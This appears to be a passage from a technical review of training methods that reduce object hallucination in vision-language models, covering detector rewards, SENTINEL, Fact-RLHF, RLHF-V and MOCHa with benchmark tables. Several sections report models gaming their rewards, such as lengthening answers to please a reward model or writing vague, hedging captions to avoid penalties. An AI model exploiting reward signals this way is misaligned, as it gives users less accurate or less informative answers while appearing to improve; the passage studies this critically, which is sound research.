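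Penalising hallucinated objects and deleting sentences that mention them both favour shorter descriptions. A response that names fewer objects has fewer chances to incur a penalty, and deleting a sentence removes its correct content along with the error. If the detector misses the bench in an image described as "A woman with a red umbrella is sitting on a bench", deleting that sentence also removes the woman and the umbrella from the training text.

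The group's evaluation nevertheless found no loss of detail. GPT-4V ranked descriptions of 300 COCO images from four models: the original LLaVA, the detector-trained version, a version trained on human feedback, and one that combined both signals. The detector version had an average rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) of 2.26 for hallucination and 2.06 for detail. The human-feedback version had 2.48 and 2.96, and the combined version had 1.97 for both. The two versions that used only one signal each outranked the original model.

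One reason to be cautious about these rankings is that GPT-4V may have formed a single overall impression of each description and applied it to nearly every question. Grounding DINO checked only whether objects were present, yet the detector version also beat the human-feedback version on attributes and relationships between objects, and its average rank was between 2.25 and 2.30 on six of the seven criteria. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and Yan and colleagues report neither coverage nor length. They acknowledge that the detector cannot check attributes, layouts or regions such as sky and grass that have no clear outline.

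SENTINEL, a more recent method, also uses a detector to check the caption's nouns, but applies the result one sentence at a time. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the model write several candidates for the next sentence of a description. A parser extracts the objects from each candidate, and a filter removes nouns for feelings, actions, places and other things that a detector could not draw a box around. This leaves the cat, the chair and the table from "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table".

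Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, then look for each object. The program labels an object as real if both find it, hallucinated if neither does, and uncertain if they disagree, and it ignores the uncertain ones. It pairs a sentence whose objects are all real with one that contains a hallucinated object, adds the good sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next sentence. The group built about 8,600 such pairs from roughly 4,000 images without human labels, then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on them with a version of DPO.

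Using two detectors instead of one roughly halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, a benchmark that measures the share of detailed image descriptions that mention an absent object. This share fell from 52.7% to 14.3% with Grounding DINO alone, to 12.3% with YOLO-World alone and to 6.6% with both. The rate also depended on how the program treated objects the detectors disagreed about. It was 4.3% in the main version, which ignores these objects, 8.3% when the program counted them as hallucinated and 10.3% when it counted them as real.

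The earlier error rates help explain the benefit. Among objects that have an 80% chance of being present, only 37% of those that a single detector fails to find are really absent. If two such detectors make independent errors, 59% of the objects that both fail to find are absent. Real detectors share some weaknesses, so the actual gain is probably smaller. The rule's drawback is that a real object has only a 36% chance of being found by both detectors, so objects that are hard to detect would seldom appear in the preferred sentences.

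Peng and colleagues also used Grounding DINO without training the model, as a filter that chose a sentence without hallucinated objects from five candidates at each step. This lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only to 33.5%, whereas training on the same detector's labels lowered it to 14.3%. Training may have worked better because the model learned to recognise its own doubtful guesses, including some the detector would have missed. But the model may also have learned to name fewer objects of every kind.

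In Peng and colleagues' results on AMBER, the share of responses that mention an absent object fell from 35.5% to 14.6%. They report AMBER's three hallucination scores for descriptions but not its coverage score, which measures how many of the objects in an image the description mentions. The published figures therefore don't show whether the model hallucinated less because it mentioned fewer objects. Compagnoni and colleagues achieved almost the same result with the same base model, and their model lost 5 points of coverage.

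The evidence that the descriptions remained detailed comes from GPT-4o-mini, which rated 300 of them from 0 to 10. The average rating for detail rose slightly, from 8.21 to 8.32. However, GPT-4o-mini was given only the description and not the image, so it could assess how detailed the text sounded but not whether it left out large parts of the scene.

SENTINEL's choice of preferred sentences could also encourage repetition, because each one mentions at least one object already named in the description. Peng and colleagues found that these sentences gave slightly lower hallucination rates on Object HalBench than sentences about new objects only (4.3% versus 4.6%). But a second sentence about the same object adds no coverage, and the benchmark does not reward the model for describing something new. Counting the distinct correct objects in each description would show whether this was a problem.

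SENTINEL also works on models that hallucinate less to begin with. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 15.0% to 4.7%. The model's scores on general question-answering benchmarks barely changed, but those benchmarks do not measure how much of an image a description covers.

### Using a detector to reward coverage

Mañas and colleagues used a detector to encourage fuller captions. They did not train the captioning model. Instead, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 30 candidate sentences at each step, and a program added the one with the highest score to the caption. The score was

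w × accuracy score + (1 − w) × coverage score

The accuracy score came from a reward model trained on pairs of responses with and without hallucinations. For the coverage score, OWLv2 listed the objects in the image. A program then converted the object names and the nouns in the caption into vectors, and counted a noun as correct if its vector was similar enough to that of any detected object. This let "sofa" match "couch" without a list of synonyms. The coverage score was the number of correct nouns divided by the number of detected objects.

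The choice of w determined the balance on COCO images:

| Setting | CHAIR_i (%) | CHAIR_s (%) | Coverage (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 | 90 |
| w = 1 (accuracy only) | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 96 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 78.6 | 98 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 | 105 |
| w = 0 (coverage only) | 24.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 109 |

Using the accuracy score alone lowered coverage by 5 points, although the captions became slightly longer. With w at 0.25, coverage returned to its original level and CHAIR_i was still half its original value. So even a detector that missed 44% of the objects provided a useful coverage signal. Using the coverage score alone produced the fullest captions, but almost three-quarters of them mentioned an absent object.

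The trade-off was different on AMBER. With w at 0.25, coverage rose from 49.3% to 63.8%, but so did the share of responses that mentioned an absent object, from 31.8% to 37.7%. With w at 0.5, coverage was 60.8% and the share was 25.4%, both better than in the original model. A weight chosen on one set of images may therefore not suit another.

These results come from choosing among sentences that the original model had already written, which limits how far the captions can drift. Training with the same score could expose a weakness in the formula, which counts matching nouns rather than distinct detected objects. If the detector finds one person and the caption mentions a "man" and a "player", both nouns may match that person and count towards coverage. A model could then raise its score by adding synonyms, so a training reward would need to count each detected object only once.

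## Fact-RLHF, a reward model that reads factual captions

A detector can check whether a dog is in the picture, but not whether the dog is asleep or whether a description of it answers the user's question. People can judge all of this, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns their judgements into a reward. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the vision-language model then trains to raise the reward model's score. But the reward model has to interpret the image itself, and it may miss the same errors as the model it is scoring.

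Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, tried to fix this by giving the reward model human-written captions along with the image. They called the method Fact-RLHF and the trained model LLaVA-RLHF. The peer-reviewed version (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024), published under the same title, adds the training details and fuller results. People preferred LLaVA-RLHF's answers, but the share of answers containing a hallucination did not fall on the group's own benchmark.

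### From human comparisons to a reward

The first stage is ordinary supervised training. The original LLaVA learned from conversations written by GPT-4. GPT-4 worked from captions and the positions of labelled objects, without seeing the images, and some of the conversations describe things that aren't there. Sun and colleagues kept 98,000 of the conversations and added 122,000 examples based on human annotations: 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions. This produced LLaVA-SFT+, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

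For the second stage, 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of answers to about 10,000 questions. They chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only in a tie. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on a set of test comparisons. One worker labelled 4,006 items, and that person's habits probably influenced the reward heavily.

One of the examples in the workers' instructions shows how this rule can favour generic text. The question is how a cat benefits from its sleeping place. One answer describes a white cat on a black couch with its front paws tucked under its chest. The other explains that cats like soft, enclosed spaces. According to the accompanying explanation, the first answer contains a hallucination because the paws are in front of the chest, and the second is accurate. But the second answer says almost nothing about this particular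 picture, so there is little in it to get wrong. (The published example also contradicts itself, since its label names the first answer as the one with fewer hallucinations.)

The reward model starts as a copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-SFT+, but outputs a single score, r, instead of text. Its training minimises

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 point corresponds to 73% and a gap of 2 points to 88%. The finished reward model agreed with the human choice in 65% of held-out comparisons. That is close to the workers' agreement with each other, but it still leaves many errors for a model to exploit.

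In the last stage, PPO trains LLaVA-SFT+ against this score on 72,000 questions, with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point.

### What the captions add

During PPO, the vision-language model receives only the image and the question. The reward model also receives five captions that people wrote for the same COCO image or, for multiple-choice questions, three short human explanations of the correct answer. The reward model was trained with the same kind of text, so it could learn to use this information.

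Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a restaurant sign. The caption reads "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food – Open 24 hours", but the model cannot read the sign and answers "American Fast Food". A reward model given only the image may be unable to read the sign either, because it started from similar weights and uses the same type of image encoder. With the caption, it only has to detect that "American" conflicts with "Mexican", which is easy for a language model. Users of the finished model don't need to supply captions, because only the reward model uses them.

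Some of the training questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions with a known correct answer. For these, a program adds 2 points to the reward if the model answers correctly and nothing if it doesn't.

The group does not report how often a reward model without captions agreed with the annotators. That comparison would have shown directly whether the captions helped the reward model recognise hallucinations.

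### Why the answers grew longer

In the group's experiments with ordinary RLHF, the model raised its reward by making its answers longer without making them more accurate. The opposite happened when Nguyen and colleagues trained on CHAIR alone. Unlike a pure hallucination penalty, a reward model trained on human preferences also rewards detail and explanation. If it often fails to detect false details, longer answers will tend to score higher.

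Sun and colleagues therefore added a term for length:

length term = k × (tokens in the answer) / 896

Here 896 is the maximum length, and k depends on the type of question. An unfinished answer also loses 8 points. The last column below uses the reward model's own scale to show how likely people would have to be to prefer the longer answer for another 20 tokens to pay off, ignoring the KL penalty:

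| Type of question | k | Effect of 20 more tokens | Break-even preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −0.22 | 56% |
| Detailed description | −40 | −0.89 | 71% |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.06 | 49% |

The deduction is largest for detailed descriptions, where an additional sentence is most likely to name an absent object. For reasoning questions, the term slightly rewards length. The term applies equally to true and false sentences, so it discourages correct detail as much as invention. The group publishes no comparison of values of k. PPO used no discounting in this experiment, so it lacked the additional pressure towards short captions in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

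Sun and colleagues do not report average answer lengths either, but their examples suggest that answers still became longer. Asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA-SFT+ gives an eight-word answer naming the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF writes 59 words and places the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. They present the longer answer as more helpful, but the airport's name may be a guess, because Houston has two large airports and the human reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to the city.

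In another example, LLaVA-RLHF hedges. The question is about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but nobody is riding it. LLaVA-SFT+ answers that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF writes about 80 words, explaining that the image does not provide enough information, that the rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary, and that assumptions about gender can be harmful. This answer avoids the false statement and mentions that the motorcycle is parked, but never plainly says that there is no rider.

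### Higher scores without fewer hallucinations

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, MMHal-Bench, to measure hallucination in open-ended answers. It has 96 questions, each about a different image, of eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about absent objects. They chose questions that the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered with a hallucination. GPT-4 grades each answer without seeing the image, using a list of object categories in the image and a human-written answer.

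The scale runs from 0 to 6. Answers without hallucinations score 3 to 6 and answers with any score 0 to 2, with more informative answers scoring higher within each range. "I cannot tell from this image" could get a 3, while a detailed description with a single hallucination gets a 2. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well and recommend using the benchmark together with LLaVA-Bench, an existing test of helpfulness. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a text-only GPT-4, and a score of 100 means the two did equally well.

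These are the results on both:

| Model | LLaVA-Bench, reasoning | LLaVA-Bench, overall | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 92.3 | 81.0 | 1.55 | 76% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 95.0 | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 109.5 | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA 13B | 92.9 | 84.9 | 1.11 | 84% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 93.9 | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 110.1 | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57% |

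The hallucination rate fell during supervised training and then stayed about the same during reinforcement learning. The MMHal-Bench score still rose because the answers became more informative. A small reduction in hallucination could have gone undetected, since one percentage point is only about one question. The abstract's claim of a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other baselines is hard to reconcile with the full results, in which the larger LLaVA-RLHF scored only 18% higher than InstructBLIP, the best model from another group.

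The largest gains on LLaVA-Bench were in reasoning, the one category in which the length term rewarded longer answers. That bonus was tiny, so the reward model's tendency to score explanations higher probably mattered more. Human evaluators also preferred LLaVA-RLHF to LLaVA-SFT+ in blind comparisons, by 35 to 20 for the smaller model and 49 to 11 for the larger one. There were 96 comparisons for each model size, and the rest were ties.

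After reinforcement learning, the model answered "yes" less often on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. On the hardest set of questions, the smaller model's share of "yes" answers fell from 49.6% to 44.0%, while its accuracy barely changed (80.2% before and 80.7% after). If half of the correct answers are "yes", these figures imply that precision rose from about 80% to 85% and recall fell from about 80% to 75%. Open-ended answers, by contrast, apparently grew longer after the same training.

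### With and without factual information

Sun and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary RLHF:

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench came from using a larger reward model. Only Fact-RLHF improved the MMHal-Bench score, which suggests that the factual information helped.

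The group describes the correctness and length terms as part of Fact-RLHF. If the ordinary RLHF runs did not include them, as the description suggests, the comparison combines three changes, and the higher score could come from the captions, the reward for correct answers or the length penalty. A run with the length term but no captions would have separated these effects, but the group does not report one. The comparison also gives only the MMHal-Bench score, not the hallucination rate, so it does not show whether the factual information reduced the number of hallucinated answers.

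A further experiment casts some doubt on the reward model. Sun and colleagues used it to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's original training conversations and trained new models on the rest. Results on MMHal-Bench and POPE hardly changed. They suggest two explanations: supervised training gives a model no negative feedback about its own errors, and the reward model may not be good enough.

### Correcting errors instead of ranking answers

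Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), who proposed a rival method in *RLHF-V*, argue that ranking whole answers gives a model a vague signal. One answer may be more complete and the other more accurate, and the ranking doesn't identify the words that made the difference. A reward model can then learn to reward an incidental feature, such as length.

In RLHF-V, people edit only the hallucinated parts of an answer. The 1,400 edited answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Each original answer is paired with its corrected version for training with a variant of DPO that gives the corrected segments five times the weight of the other text. Because the two versions are largely identical, the model has less opportunity to learn a preference for longer answers. The method also needs no separate reward model.

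Yu and colleagues' results include LRV, an earlier method for reducing hallucination:

| Model | Descriptions with an absent object | Object mentions that are false | Answers with any hallucination | LLaVA-Bench, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 63.0% | 29.5% | 80.8% | 74.3 |
| LRV | 32.3% | 22.3% | 82.9% | 47.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1% | 18.9% | 72.6% | 74.3 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2% | 7.5% | 55.5% | 75.3 |

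The first two columns come from Object HalBench, and the third comes from human checks of 146 answers for errors of every kind. LLaVA-RLHF did better than the original LLaVA on all three measures. But it also had a newer language model and more supervised training data, and Yu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-SFT+, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

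Answer length can distort such a comparison, as LRV's results show. LRV produced fewer descriptions that mentioned an absent object than LLaVA-RLHF did, but a larger share of the objects it mentioned were absent, as one would expect from a model that names few objects. LRV also had the highest hallucination rate in the human checks and by far the lowest score for detailed description.

Yu and colleagues say that LRV reduces hallucination by limiting response length, and that this makes answers less helpful without solving the underlying problem. The limit came from LRV's training data. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to write answers of fewer than 30 words and removed any longer ones, because long synthetic answers often contained unsupported details. They also tried to reduce hallucination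 by including many questions about absent objects or false attributes, to teach models to reject false premises.

Yu and colleagues found LLaVA-RLHF's short-form answers more engaging, but it often added lengthy material that was less reasonable or relevant. When asked for the time of day in a kitchen photograph, it wrote three paragraphs and cited the bottles, bowls and potted plant as evidence of daytime. It also still guessed objects from context. Its hallucination rate for ten common living-room objects was 23.7% across all images but 34.5% in images of living rooms.

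About half of RLHF-V's improvement came from supervised training. Before preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on VQAv2, a set of visual questions with human answers. This alone reduced the share of answers with any hallucination from 74.7% to 65.1%, and the full method reduced it to 55.5%. They do not report object coverage.

### What human captions leave out

A caption is good evidence against an answer that contradicts it. But captions leave out much of what an image shows, so a detail may be correct even if none of the five captions mentions it.

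How much a missing mention should count depends on the object. Let p be the probability, judging by the image alone, that an object is present, and let m be the chance that at least one caption would mention it if it were. If captions never mention absent objects, the probability that an unmentioned object is present is

p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

Suppose the reward model assigns an 80% probability to a dog being in the image. Captions would almost always mention a dog that was present (m = 0.9), so if they don't, the probability falls to 29%. For a spoon with the same initial probability but m = 0.1, it falls only to 78%. A good reward model would therefore give a low score to a response that mentions a dog when the captions don't, but largely ignore the same mismatch for a spoon. If it penalised both equally, training would teach the vision-language model to omit small objects and background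 details even when it recognises them.

The Fact-RLHF reward model receives the image as well as the captions, so in principle it could learn to distinguish hallucinated details from correct ones that the captions omit. But it was trained on only about 10,000 comparisons, and its input labels the captions just as "Factual Information". The Fact-RLHF paper does not test how the model scores correct details that are missing from the captions.

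Denser annotations would reduce the problem. For most of their data, Liu and colleagues used Visual Genome, in which an image typically has about 21 separately described regions. The descriptions for one picture of an elephant include green chairs, white umbrellas and an orange bucket, which a one-sentence caption could omit. But Visual Genome does not record facial expressions, so Liu and colleagues removed questions about them.

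MMHal-Bench has the same weakness because GPT-4 grades answers from text alone. GPT-4 is told that the human answer may be incomplete and that it should be cautious. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases when deciding whether answers from two models contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues nevertheless judged GPT-4's grading unreliable because the annotations were incomplete, and had people check the answers instead. People found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, while GPT-4 found them in 57%.

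Later rewards use captions differently from Fact-RLHF. MOCHa tests whether a generated caption contradicts the reference captions. ClaimDiff-RL uses a reference caption to decide what to check in the image, but doesn't treat the caption as ground truth.

### Later methods and their coverage

Much of the later work on preference training dropped the separate reward model and replaced human rankings with corrections or labels from other models. For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) used GPT-4V to find and revise the hallucinations in a model's answers. The model then trained on the revised answers before preference tuning, so that it was no longer unlikely to produce them. The whole process used 4,800 examples. In AVES-DPO, the method in *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), the model verifies and corrects its own answers.

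*Aligning with Your Own Voice* also includes a new test of LLaVA-RLHF. These are its AMBER results for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Responses with a hallucination (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.5 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 42.5 | 52.3 |
| mDPO | 24.5 | 52.4 |
| oDPO | 25.1 | 53.4 |
| SENTINEL | 14.6 | 43.7 |
| AVES-DPO | 12.6 | 40.8 |

In the first two rows, LLaVA-1.5, a later model trained without reinforcement learning, hallucinated less often than LLaVA-RLHF at nearly the same coverage. This is not a before-and-after comparison, because LLaVA-RLHF did not start from LLaVA-1.5. The gap was smaller at 13 billion parameters, where 31.0% of LLaVA-1.5's responses and 35.7% of LLaVA-RLHF's contained hallucinations.

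The table also gives coverage for SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues' detector-based method, which their own AMBER results lack. SENTINEL's coverage was 7 points lower than LLaVA-1.5's, so part of its reduction in hallucination probably came from naming fewer objects. AVES-DPO's coverage was almost 10 points lower. The other two methods, mDPO and oDPO, trained on feedback from GPT-4V and reduced hallucination by less, but their coverage was slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5's. Their scores come from earlier publications, so small differences may reflect the test set-up, but they suggest that a model can hallucinate less without covering less of the image.

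## MOCHa, a reward that tests captions for contradiction

Fact-RLHF needed about 10,000 human comparisons to train its reward model. Like Fact-RLHF, MOCHa relies on human captions of the training images, but it scores new captions with two existing language models and needs no human comparisons. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues designed it for captioning models that write a single sentence (*Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, 2023). They expected a reward for accuracy alone to make captions less informative, so they paired it with a reward for detail. The combination reduced hallucination slightly without making the captions worse. When they removed the reward for detail, hallucination fell further, but the captions became shorter and vaguer.

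### Natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a sentence must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral), given that another sentence is true.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They did this mostly by showing people a photo's caption without the photo and asking for one new sentence of each kind. In their instructions, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because there may or may not be a stick.

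MOCHa uses the language model BART, trained on a later dataset called MNLI. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), MNLI takes its first sentences from nine sources of written and spoken English rather than from image captions.

### The three reward terms

The fidelity term is

fidelity = 1 − 2p

where p is the probability, according to BART, that the new caption contradicts a reference caption. The term runs from −1 for a certain contradiction to 1 for none, and the program averages it over all the references for the image. A caption that contradicts one of five references and none of the others therefore still gets 0.6.

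The adequacy term is the BERTScore F1, rescaled to run from roughly −1 to 1. BERTScore turns the words of both captions into vectors and matches each word to the most similar one in the other caption. The F1 is low if the new caption leaves out much of the reference or adds much that isn't in it.

The third term is the KL penalty:

K = −log(caption's current probability / its probability in the original model)

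The total reward is

α × fidelity + (1 − α) × adequacy + β × K

Ben-Kish and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main runs and β between 0.004 and 0.06, depending on the model. At each step, the model wrote ten captions for each of ten images. The program subtracted the average reward for an image from the reward of each of its captions, added the KL penalty, and updated the model with PPO.

Suppose the reference is "A woman throws a red frisbee to a brown dog in a park". The values of p and adequacy below are invented for illustration:

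| Caption | p | Fidelity | Adequacy | Total with α = 0.5, before KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman throws a tennis ball to a brown dog in a park | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| An animal is outside | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| A woman tosses a red frisbee to her dog in the park | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The caption with the invented tennis ball scores clearly lower than the accurate one on fidelity, but about the same on adequacy because most of the words match. The vague caption scores clearly lower than the detailed one on adequacy, but slightly higher on fidelity. Since the false caption beats the vague one on adequacy and loses to it on fidelity, their ranking depends on α. With these numbers, the vague caption ranks higher unless α is below about 0.25.

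The KL penalty does not depend on the references. If training made "An animal is outside" ten times as likely as it was in the original model, the penalty would lower the caption's reward by 0.06 × ln 10, or 0.14 points, at the highest β.

### Results on four captioning models

Ben-Kish and colleagues trained four models on COCO. The table shows scores before and after training. OpenCHAIR is their own measure of hallucination for objects beyond the COCO list, and lower is better for every column except CIDEr:

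| Model | CHAIR_s (%) | OpenCHAIR (%) | Average p | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Base | 2.8 → 2.5 | 17.6 → 16.4 | 0.206 → 0.176 | 87.5 → 91.3 |
| BLIP-Large | 3.5 → 3.1 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 0.244 → 0.206 | 138.4 → 139.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.6 → 2.3 | 17.0 → 16.6 | 0.207 → 0.199 | 144.3 → 144.3 |
| GIT-Base | 2.9 → 2.7 | 24.7 → 22.9 | 0.284 → 0.221 | 128.1 → 128.4 |

The improvements are consistent but small. On 5,000 test images, BLIP-Large's drop in CHAIR_s means about 20 fewer captions with hallucinated objects. The models had little room to improve on this measure because they wrote short captions and had already trained on COCO. BLIP-Large also improved on Flickr30K, another set of photographs, where its average p fell from 0.335 to 0.296.

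The size of the OpenCHAIR gain is uncertain. For BLIP-Large, the scores above imply a relative improvement of about 5%, but elsewhere the paper reports 8% in one test and 2% in another. Ben-Kish and colleagues also report a 20% improvement on the roughly half of images where the model hallucinated before or after training. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because the model never hallucinated on the other images. Excluding them should raise the hallucination rates before and after training by about the same factor, leaving the relative improvement near 5%.

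TLC-A, an earlier method, shows why a wider vocabulary matters. It ranks candidate captions by the model's confidence in the COCO objects they name. It lowered BLIP-Large's CHAIR_s to 2.8%, better than MOCHa's 3.1%, but left the OpenCHAIR score at 19.2%. MOCHa, whose reward has no object list, improved both scores.

### Removing one term at a time

Ben-Kish and colleagues then trained BLIP-Large without each term in turn:

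| Training | CHAIR_s (%) | Average p | BERTScore | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.244 | 0.679 | 138.4 |
| Full reward | 3.1 | 0.206 | 0.682 | 139.6 |
| Without fidelity | 4.4 | 0.249 | 0.691 | 142.3 |
| Without adequacy | 2.3 | 0.174 | 0.660 | 132.9 |
| Without the KL penalty | 1.9 | 0.135 | 0.620 | 98.9 |

Without the fidelity term in the reward, the model's captions became more similar to the references but named absent objects more often. Rohrbach and colleagues had found that using CIDEr as a reward had the same side effect in most of the models they examined both with and without it.

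The two runs with the lowest hallucination rates produced the least useful captions. For a photograph of a vintage car in a field, the model trained without adequacy wrote "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties", while the model trained with the full reward wrote "A vintage car parked on a field next to people". The model trained without the KL penalty described a painting of oranges, a bowl, a candle and a pitcher as "a painting of some items".

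Removing either the adequacy term or the KL penalty showed that the other was not enough by itself. Without the KL penalty, the model gave up some similarity to the references to lower the risk of contradiction, which suggests that generic wording was an easy way to raise the total reward.

Caption length also depended on the balance between the terms:

| α | 0 (adequacy only) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (fidelity only) |
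|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 20.4 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |

Removing adequacy therefore shortened captions by about a quarter compared with the balanced reward. The 20-word average for adequacy alone is puzzling because that run had the highest CIDEr score, and CIDEr normally falls sharply when captions are much longer than the references. The lengths may come from a different set-up. Ben-Kish and colleagues do not report object coverage for any of these runs, so the only evidence for lost detail is the lengths, the similarity scores and a few examples.

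### OpenCHAIR

COCO's 80 categories leave out everyday objects such as shoes and guitars. To test captions on a wider range, Ben-Kish and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write COCO-style captions with more varied objects. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL then produced a picture for each caption, and the researchers removed the 3% of pairs that failed a manual check. The resulting benchmark has about 5,000 images and 2,400 kinds of object, more than half of which appear three times or fewer.

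To score a model, a program extracts the concrete nouns from the caption the model writes for each image. It then gives Llama-2 the caption used to generate the image and asks whether such an image contains each object. The score is the share of answers that are "no", excluding the few objects about which Llama-2 is unsure.

Suppose the original caption is "A child playing the drums" and the model writes "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no hallucination, because its synonym list puts "man" and "child" in the same category and doesn't include guitars. OpenCHAIR counts both the man and the guitar as hallucinated. CHAIR also accepts "duck" for a goose, because it counts both as birds.

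OpenCHAIR makes a different kind of mistake. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked each metric by hand on its own images, using captions from four models. Added together, their counts are:

| | CHAIR | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Objects checked | 1,712 | 1,712 |
| Absent objects | 45 | 199 |
| Absent objects the metric caught | 31 | 197 |
| Present objects it wrongly counted as hallucinated | 8 | 167 |

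OpenCHAIR detected almost every hallucinated object, while CHAIR missed about a third. But 46% of the objects that OpenCHAIR counted as hallucinated were in the image. The true hallucination rate in its sample was 11.6%, but OpenCHAIR's estimate would have been 21.3%.

Ben-Kish and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on present objects and on absent ones. OpenCHAIR scores at least 0.93 on this measure for every model, while CHAIR scores 0.77 to 0.90. Balanced accuracy gives the 199 absent objects as much weight as the 1,513 present ones, so it does not show how many of OpenCHAIR's reported hallucinations are false alarms.

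The false alarms arise because an image generator adds things its instructions don't mention. A captioning model can therefore improve its OpenCHAIR score by leaving out real background objects, and OpenCHAIR has no coverage score that would show the omission. *AdaIAT* (2026) still used the benchmark, testing LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 of its images. It found that two earlier methods, PAI and HGAI, lowered the hallucination rate but also made the wording noticeably less varied.

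### Details that no reference mentions

MOCHa's fidelity term has the opposite problem of missing some hallucinated objects. It penalises only contradictions, and an object that the references never mention is usually neutral, like the stick in Bowman and colleagues' example. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018), which matched Bowman and colleagues' sentence pairs to the original photographs, points out that a neutral sentence can be true or false of the image.

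Suppose the model writes "A woman throws a red frisbee to a brown dog in a park beside a bench", and the reference caption doesn't mention a bench. Fidelity would be about as high as for the accurate caption, whether or not the bench exists. The extra words may lower BERTScore a little, but by the same amount whether the bench is real or invented. The reward can therefore detect a tennis ball in place of the frisbee, but not an invented bench. This is a serious limitation for models that write long descriptions, because a one-sentence reference will omit most of their details.

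The inference model can also label compatible captions as contradictory. Bowman and colleagues explain that the label depends on whether both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. Two accurate captions of a busy photograph can describe different people, and a model that treats them as the same person may label the captions contradictory. This could partly explain why BLIP-Large's average p was 0.244 when only 3.5% of its captions named an absent COCO object, though wrong actions and objects outside the COCO list would also raise p. Ben-Kish and colleagues do not report how often BART labels two human captions of the same image contradictory, which would show how much of the 0.244 is noise.

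A later experiment by some of the same researchers points in this direction. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) split long captions into separate statements and used Gemini to compare each one with a detailed reference. They discarded neutral results because those statements might be right or wrong. For PaliGemma, a small vision-language model trained on synthetic captions, 39% of statements contradicted the reference, but people who looked at the images judged only 19% to be false. The text comparison gave the higher figure in 10 of 12 such tests, although people checked only about 20 images per model.

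### Other ways to treat neutral captions

A stricter reward can penalise neutral captions too. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, started from CIDEr and subtracted a fixed penalty if the probability of entailment was below 0.33. During training, their model captioned a video of a man and a woman as "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool". The caption's CIDEr score was high because most of the words matched, but its entailment score was 0.02.

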